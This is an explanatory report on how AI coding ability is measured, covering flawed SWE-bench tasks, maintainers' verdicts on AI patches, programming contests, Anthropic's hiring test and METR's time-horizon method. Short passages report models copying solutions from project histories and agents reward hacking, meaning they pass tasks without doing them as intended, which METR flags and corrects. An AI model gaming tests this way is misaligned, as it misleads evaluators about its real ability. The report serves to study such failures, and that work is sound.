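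Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the Verified tasks were faulty. The two estimates may differ partly because the reviewers set different standards, but OpenAI's is a minimum, since it audited only the tasks that o3 had struggled with. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A competitor's model held the top score when OpenAI published the audit, but OpenAI's later treatment of SWE-bench Pro, the test it recommended as a replacement, makes self-interest a less convincing explanation for the audit.

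SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that they cover four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified covers only Python. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

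Some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible, so a model could honestly score more than 70%. The engineers gave weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, 512 were sound. The top score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 75 must have come from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

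These faults distort old scores in both directions. Strict tests and vague descriptions make scores too low, especially for strong models, because weak models would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Weak tests and leaked answers make scores too high, and leaks probably help newer models most. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues found little sign of leakage. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of issues from before 2023 and 4.2% of later ones. Nobody has measured the net effect on the models of 2025 and 2026, so the audits make the rate of progress on SWE-bench more uncertain but don't show that it was faster or slower than the scores suggest.

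To avoid leaked questions, LiveCodeBench keeps adding newly published problems from programming contests, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training. But contest problems are short and self-contained, much closer to HumanEval's problems than to fixing a bug in a large code base.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to carry out by typing commands, as an engineer does when managing a computer. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44% on a harder version, Terminal-Bench Hard, which was the best result among the models Artificial Analysis had tested. The same model had just scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so in late 2025 AI could appear either to have nearly mastered software work or to fail most of the time, depending on the test. Several generations of models have followed, so 44% should not be taken as the state of the art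 in late 2026.

### Whether anyone would use the code

Even a sound test checks only whether code works. A project's maintainers also need code that is readable, follows the project's conventions, and comes with documentation and its own tests. In two studies, METR compared people's judgments of code written by AI agents with the results of the automatic tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed the tests. They judged that none of the 15 could be added to the project without changes, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for. All four that passed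 lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers averaged on these tasks. Such code is therefore useful, though unfinished. But an average over four solutions is unreliable, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

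The second study is much stronger. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the patches covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. They could accept the patch or ask for changes.

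METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so their verdicts partly reflect taste or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. The models' scores fell by 24 points on average, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance can't explain the gap. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug, so the tests had missed real errors. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 4 Opus passed many more of the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of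 its patches, because most of its gain came from patches that now worked but were badly written.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the patch after comments from the maintainer. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work. On the other hand, the maintainers were lenient in ignoring whether a patch came with its own tests. They also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

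METR's evidence on the pace of improvement is much weaker than its evidence on the level. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts, but METR could not tell whether the two measures were growing at different rates.

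### Three doubling times from two scores

If we take SWE-bench Verified scores at face value, we can use them to estimate how long programming ability took to double. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on 13 August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% about 15.4 months later. To apply the formula T = t / log₂(N/N₀), we have to choose a quantity N. There are at least three options: the score itself, the error rate (which halves instead of doubling), or the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure.

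| Quantity | August 2024 | November 2025 | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.2% | 80.9% | 2.4 times higher | 12 months |
| Error rate | 66.8% | 19.1% | 3.5 times lower | 8.5 months |
| Odds of success | 0.50 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 8.5 times higher | 5 months |

All three calculations are correct. The odds are the score divided by the error rate. A higher score also means a lower error rate, so the odds always have the shortest doubling time of the three.

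The three measures also give different forecasts. If each kept doubling or halving at the same pace for another year, the score would reach 162%, which is impossible. The error rate would fall to 7%, for a score of 93%, and the odds would rise to about 22 to 1, for a score of 96%. The last two results are mathematically possible, but both exceed the 83.6% ceiling that would apply if the faulty tasks were truly impossible.

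The audits and METR's results widen the range further. In the table below, the middle column leaves out the 82 faulty tasks and assumes that neither model passed any of them. The last column assumes that maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions at both dates. Both assumptions are reasonable readings of the evidence, though neither is exactly right.

| Quantity | As published | Without the faulty tasks | With half the passes rejected |
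|---|---|---|---|
| Score doubles in | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Error rate halves in | 8.5 months | 3.6 months | 32 months |
| Odds double in | 5 months | 2.8 months | 8.7 months |

The score's doubling time stays the same because each adjustment multiplies both scores by the same number. The error rate's halving time varies almost ninefold because it depends on how far each model was from a perfect score, which the adjustments for faulty tasks and for maintainers' rejections change in opposite directions.

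## Direct comparisons with skilled engineers

Programming contests compare AI systems directly with people, whereas a benchmark score only measures how far a model is from the maximum. In these contests, AI systems went from slightly below the average entrant in 2022 to first place in 2026, though they often used far more computing power than their human opponents.

### Ratings on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests. Entrants write programs to solve short mathematical puzzles, and the site runs the programs on a set of tests. It rates entrants with a version of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In that system, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

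P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

An entrant rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of finishing higher, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. The ratings have no true zero, so an entrant rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

DeepMind's AlphaCode was close to the average entrant in Codeforces programming contests in 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that 54.3% of entrants did better than it, averaged over ten contests, with a best case of 48.4% and a worst case of 77.2%. *Programming Is Hard* (2022) gives its estimated rating as 1238. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4, which placed it in the bottom 5% of users.

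AlphaCode was a specialised system that generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem and chose ten to submit, while GPT-4 was a general model. A chart that joined their ratings would wrongly suggest that AI had become worse at programming in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a more consistent series. The company simulated Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all held after the models' training data ended, using the full set of tests and the usual time limits. The results are OpenAI's own estimates, since the models did not enter live contests.

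| System | Simulated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra training in programming) | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a method for choosing among its attempts | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

The two o1-ioi rows are for the same model but differ by 407 points, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The whole gain came from choosing better among the programs the model wrote.

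Percentiles from different sources can be hard to compare. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had recently entered a contest, while o1-preview's slightly higher rating put it in the top 38%. The two sources probably compared the systems with different groups of people.

Taken literally, the ratings also imply an absurdly short doubling time of about two weeks. The odds of winning double with every 120 points of rating difference (400 × log₁₀ 2), so the 1,916 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to 16 doublings. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 that December. Nobody could check the implied odds of 60,000 to 1 by holding contests. The calculation also compares a model without reasoning training with one that reasoned at length and tested its own code.

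### The student olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each, and they earn partial credit for solving easier versions. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad under the same time and submission limits as human contestants. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. If OpenAI had picked the 50 submissions per problem at random from the programs the model wrote, the average score would have been 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions each.

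In 2025, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to one of the company's researchers. This put OpenAI in the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that the system had the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, and that OpenAI used general-purpose models without training one specially for the contest.

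A system from the chipmaker NVIDIA then beat every contestant's score in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best student and 361.12 for a gold medal. They ran it during the contest, before the problems became public, so it could not have seen the answers in training. It had no internet access and was allowed the same 50 submissions per problem. However, the run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it.

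The system also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. For each problem, it generated up to 1,800 candidate programs in five rounds, submitted ten per round, and used the resulting scores to improve the next round. Ficek and colleagues accept that the system and the students did not have equal resources. After the contest, they ran a simpler version of the method five times. It scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.7, so even on these problems the system would not have beaten the best student every time.

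*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold-medal results on the 2025 olympiad problems from a much smaller open model, with 30 billion parameters. The problems had been public for months by then, so this is weaker evidence than a live result. When Ficek and colleagues tested the same model with one attempt per problem, it earned 37% of the available points, well below the 73% required for gold. Its gold-medal result must therefore have depended heavily on making many attempts.

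In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its system solved 10, which would have placed it second.

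The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that an official judge marked OpenAI's submissions alongside the students'. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5, which was publicly available, solved 11 of the 12 problems, as many as the best student team. An unreleased experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission, which gave OpenAI its one-problem lead.

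### Finals against professionals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan are a harder test than student contests because they bring together about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers of any age. In the algorithm final, competitors solve problems with exact answers. In the heuristic final, they write programs for one open-ended problem with no known best answer, such as planning a production process, and are ranked by how good their programs' results are.

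Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, won the 2025 heuristic final, beating the company's model by 9.5% after ten hours, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The model had led for most of the contest and finished ahead of all the other finalists. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) notes that Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of competitions, so the result may understate what he could do when rested.

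By January 2026, an AI system had won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest. The Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its agent finished ahead of 804 people and used about $1,300 of computing. Aliyeva (2026) reports in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that the contest lasted four hours and the agent ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is evidence that an AI system doesn't always need hundreds of chips to beat a large field.

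OpenAI won both finals in 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, which the company's models had not been good enough to enter a year earlier. The best human finalist solved three. The system won by 8,300 points to 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That is nearly twice the score, but the problems were worth different amounts, from 900 to 2,500 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*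 (2026). If they had all been worth the same, the ratio would have been five to three.

These were exhibition matches at an event OpenAI sponsored, but AtCoder set the problems and the rules, which made everyone in the heuristic final wait five minutes between submissions. The algorithm final also shows that the system wasn't just faster than the people. It failed repeatedly on the two hardest problems and took about three hours to solve the first of them, and no human finalist solved the other. An OpenAI researcher told viewers that the company's system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

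Together, the 2026 results are strong evidence that the best AI systems can beat the best people at competitive programming. They are weaker evidence about engineering ability, partly because nobody has to maintain the winning program after the contest.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's test for performance engineers is closer to real work. Tristan Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he designed it and why he had to redesign it twice. Candidates receive a working program for an imaginary chip, simulated in software, and must make the program run as fast as possible. Their score is the number of clock cycles it takes, so lower is better.

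The starting program does one operation at a time, but the chip can do many at once. Candidates speed the program up by processing several numbers with one instruction, packing different instructions into the same cycle, and managing the chip's small working memory by hand. The program traces paths through a branching data structure, which requires no knowledge of AI. Candidates may use AI tools, as they would on the job.

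The first version allowed four hours. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of the candidates. For the second version, Hume started the task at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and added new features to the chip. Hume also cut the limit to two hours, mainly because the longer test was hard for candidates to schedule.

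That version lasted several months, until Hume tried Claude Opus 4.5 on it before the model's release in November 2025. The model passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory prevented any further gain. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours, it had matched the best human score.

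| Who did the work | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with extra computing power | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human candidate | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | About 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing power | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing power | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with an improved scaffold | Many hours | 1,363 |

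Like Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* states that the model beat every human candidate, which is a stronger claim than a tie. It also specifies the two-hour limit. According to a footnote, this result came from running many attempts in parallel and selecting among them. If that was the 1,579-cycle result, the model's program took 12% fewer cycles than the best candidate's.

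The candidate who set the human record had also made heavy use of Claude 4. The test therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 with a strong engineer directing an earlier Claude, which is arguably a harder standard to beat than an engineer working unaided. However, Hume introduced the two-hour version only after testing Opus 4, so the record covers several months of candidates, not all of the 1,000 or more who have taken the test since early 2024.

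Hume reports that the fastest human solution, made without a time limit, was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with a great deal of computing power. Claude's slowing progress helps to explain the gap, as it cut the program to 1,579 cycles in its first two hours but removed only another 92 in the next nine and a half. Hume was writing about the Claude models of late 2025, and later models may have closed the gap.

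Hume tried twice to write a test that Claude Opus 4.5 could not beat. He based the first on a difficult problem from his own work, rearranging data within a chip without causing delays. Claude solved it when he let it think longer. He suspects its training data included many engineers' solutions to similar problems.

Hume's second attempt at a new test worked. Candidates now solve puzzles in a tiny, unfamiliar programming language, using as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and Hume's colleagues could beat it on the others. This is evidence that the model was weaker on unfamiliar problems. It isn't evidence that people were better in general, because Hume kept the puzzles that Claude did badly on. The old test had worked because it resembled the job, and Hume regrets that the new one doesn't.

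### How the number of hours changes the winner

METR's *RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues (2024), varied the time limit. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, which METR also uses to measure time horizons. One kind of task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. The researchers recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

With two hours in total for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts and only the best one counted, so this result doesn't show what one person could do in four working days.

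A score of zero on RE-Bench means no improvement on the starting solution, so "four times as high" means four times as much progress from that point, on a scale the researchers chose. But people overtook the agents however we read the ratios. Agents made quick early gains and then slowed down, while people used the extra time better. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so people would probably need longer to overtake them now.

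### Why 52 times faster is not 52 times better

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

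If we treat the speed-up as a measure of ability, it doubled every 2.7 months. But a speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so it measures what happened to the code. Suppose the original code took an hour to run:

| | Speed-up | New running time | Time saved | Times the running time halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 times | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.6 |
| Skilled researcher | 4 times | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 2 |
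| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times | 1.2 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 5.7 |

Mythos Preview's code would run 13 times as fast as the researcher's, but it would save only 31% more time and achieve fewer than three times as many halvings of the running time. All three comparisons are correct, but none shows how many times more capable Mythos Preview is than the researcher.

A large speed-up can also come from a single idea. If a program handles one number at a time on a chip that can handle 16 at once, an engineer who notices this might make it up to 16 times faster, while an equally skilled colleague who misses it gains almost nothing.

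The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting code. If Anthropic had added a needless step that doubled the running time, and everyone had removed it, the three results would have been 6, 8 and 104 times. If the original code had been so good that nobody could make it more than five times faster, Mythos Preview would have looked only slightly better than the researcher. Anthropic warns about this in a footnote and advises readers to compare models and people on the same task, not to focus on the absolute number. It adds that this number is not the speed-up to expect in real training.

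That comparison shows rapid progress on this task. In May 2025 the newest model did slightly worse than a researcher given four to eight hours, and in April 2026 the newest model did far better. But the comparison doesn't show that a person could never make the code 52 times faster. Anthropic gives no human result for a week or a month of work, so "superhuman" applies only to what someone can do in a day. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it estimated the researcher's result.

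### Where AI has the advantage

AI systems do best in these comparisons partly because the tests all have short time limits, complete instructions and automatic scoring.

Short time limits favour AI because people need time to understand a problem. Hume found that candidates typically spent the first of their two hours reading before they improved anything. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the hiring threshold by then. As Wiblin suggests, people who already knew the software might be much faster.

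Automatic scoring matters even more, because it lets an AI system get better results by using more computing power. If one attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 200 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one right answer (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). As with Codex's 100 attempts on HumanEval, this helps only if a test can identify an attempt that works.

Ficek and colleagues measured how much feedback helped. On the 2025 informatics olympiad, their larger model's score rose from 344 after one round of submissions to 502 after five, from below the gold threshold to well above it. Olympiad contestants see how many points each submission earned, while ICPC contestants see only whether a program passed. On the ICPC, the same model went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. This may be partly because few unsolved problems remained, but the researchers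 suggest that pass-or-fail feedback also gave the system less information.

Tasks with complete instructions leave out much of what engineers do. Hume writes that Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty of work, and that more of it is now difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively in a short time. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches for METR judged some of the same qualities.

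None of this makes the AI systems' wins unfair or unimportant. Some valuable engineering does have a clear goal and an automatic score. The best example is making a program faster, and a company that needs this done can also run 200 attempts and keep the best. By 2026, it was reasonable to claim that AI outperformed elite engineers at this kind of work, at least over a few hours. The evidence is much weaker for work where engineers must decide what to build or judge whether a result is good.

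How long people need to catch up with AI may be a better sign of progress than the winning margin. On RE-Bench in 2024, experts overtook the agents at around eight hours. In AtCoder's heuristic final, a person narrowly won after ten hours in 2025, and a year later Dębiak guessed that people would need several more days. The time needed is clearly rising, but two results from different tasks and people, plus one guess, aren't enough to estimate a rate.

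## How METR measures time horizons, and what it has found

METR's time horizon places dozens of models on one scale of human working time, so researchers can use it to estimate how fast AI capabilities are growing, which they can't do from a few contest results. The Indian Express describes METR as a 30-person organisation that split from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Investors now study its chart of time horizons as closely as researchers do.

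Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and later extended it to OpenAI's o3. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They used the results to estimate each agent's time horizon, which they plotted against the model's release date.

### The tasks and the people

The original set had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people one minute to 30 hours. Seven were the RE-Bench research tasks, which METR counts as eight hours each. Models from before 2023 needed easier tasks, so Kwa and colleagues also wrote 66 single-step ones that take one to 30 seconds.

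One of the shortest tasks takes people about three seconds. They see four file names (run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md) and choose the one that is a shell script, a file of commands for the computer. In a 56-minute task, they work out from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a Python script to do it. In an eight-hour task, they write custom programs for a graphics chip to speed up a tool that tests trading decisions on past data. The goal is to make the tool 30 times faster while keeping all its features.

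To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asked them to finish as quickly as they could. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that they generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

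The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. They nearly always succeeded on the very short tasks. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which are longer, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%, so a 50% success rate is a more demanding standard than it sounds.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3.7 hours, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or 2.5 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits a method that uses the logarithms of times throughout.

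This average excludes failed attempts, which probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who gave up after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

### From attempts to a time horizon

METR gives each model a scaffold, which METR chooses and adjusts using a small, separate set of tasks. In the original study, each agent attempted every task about eight times. METR now uses six attempts per task, each with limits on time and tokens.

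The method requires each attempt to be scored as a success or failure, but some tasks have a continuous score. For those, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold meant to represent human performance. To succeed on RE-Bench, an agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Some agents get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review those attempts and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

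Many tasks are variations on one another, so a large group of similar tasks could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its group, so that a group of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

They next fit a curve to each agent's results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t))).

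Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b to the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b).

The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on b. In the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies that b was between about 0.8 and 1.

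Claude Opus 4.5 had a much flatter curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on the original task set as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of nearly 11, so b was about 0.58. The formula then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
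| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The model's 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, so someone who needed it to be right four times out of five would have seen no progress. But these differences seem to average out over longer periods. Across all the models in the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

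METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of faults in their tests, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have to look up fewer things.

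An agent with a two-hour time horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original task set was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again on the same task will therefore often produce the same result.

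METR also wants long tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel in an hour. This requirement excludes much work that takes people a long time only because there is a lot of it.

As Wiblin noted, the human times often come from people who were new to the software. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't correspond to an established employee's working day. These horizons are for software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

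### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the pace, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log h = α + β × release date.

If dates are in days, the doubling time is (log 2)/β days. For models from 2019 to 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculated the interval by repeating the estimate 10,000 times on random resamples of the task groups, tasks and attempts.

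The individual horizons are much less certain than the slope of the line. If every human time in the data were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but this would add the same amount to every value of log h and leave the slope β unchanged. An error distorts the doubling time only if it affects early and late models differently. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

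METR also reported that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear one. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. That is nearly 12 doublings, so even large errors in the estimates for individual models would not account for most of the growth.

The horizons grew partly because agents became less likely to repeat actions that had failed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 could do more of the tasks and so failed on harder ones.

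METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), in January 2026. The original set is called TH1.0. The table lists its main results.

| Published | Tasks | What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | TH1.0 | Doubling time, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Doubling time since 2023 | 131 days |
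| January 2026 | TH1.1 | Doubling time since 2024 | 89 days |
| March 2026 | TH1.1 | Correction of a statistical mistake | Recent horizons up to 20% shorter |
| May 2026 | TH1.1 | 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | Doubling time across both task sets | 3.6 months, as reported |

The choice of start date affects the estimated doubling time far more than the change of task set does. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, sevenfold if they double every 131 days, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days. All three doubling times come from METR's January announcement.

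Growth seems to have been faster in the later years. Lee gives rounded horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 3.3 doublings in the first 21 months, or one every 6.3 months, and 4.2 doublings in the next 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. The change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, of which o1 was OpenAI's first, but three models are too few to establish what caused it.

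Kwa and colleagues had already found signs of a faster trend. The time horizon of o3 was further above their long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Using only models from 2024, they estimated a doubling time of 143 days. They had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because it would be based on seven models.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of around 70 days, half as long. At least part of the difference comes from the human times, which were estimated by the developers who had reviewed the benchmark and assumed an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. For the easiest tasks, these estimates were too low compared with the times METR's contractors took. The early, weaker models solved mostly easy tasks, so the low estimates shortened their horizons more than those of later models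 and made growth look steeper.

### Two models or a whole series

We can also calculate a doubling time from just two models. In METR's January table, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. They came out on 14 March 2023 and 24 November 2025, 986 days apart. The number of doublings is

log₂(320 / 3.5) = 6.5,

so each doubling took 986 / 6.5, or about 151 days.

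METR's own estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days. It comes from a regression, which fits the line that passes as close as possible to all the models, whereas a calculation from only two models ignores those in between. Both calculations are correct and use the same data.

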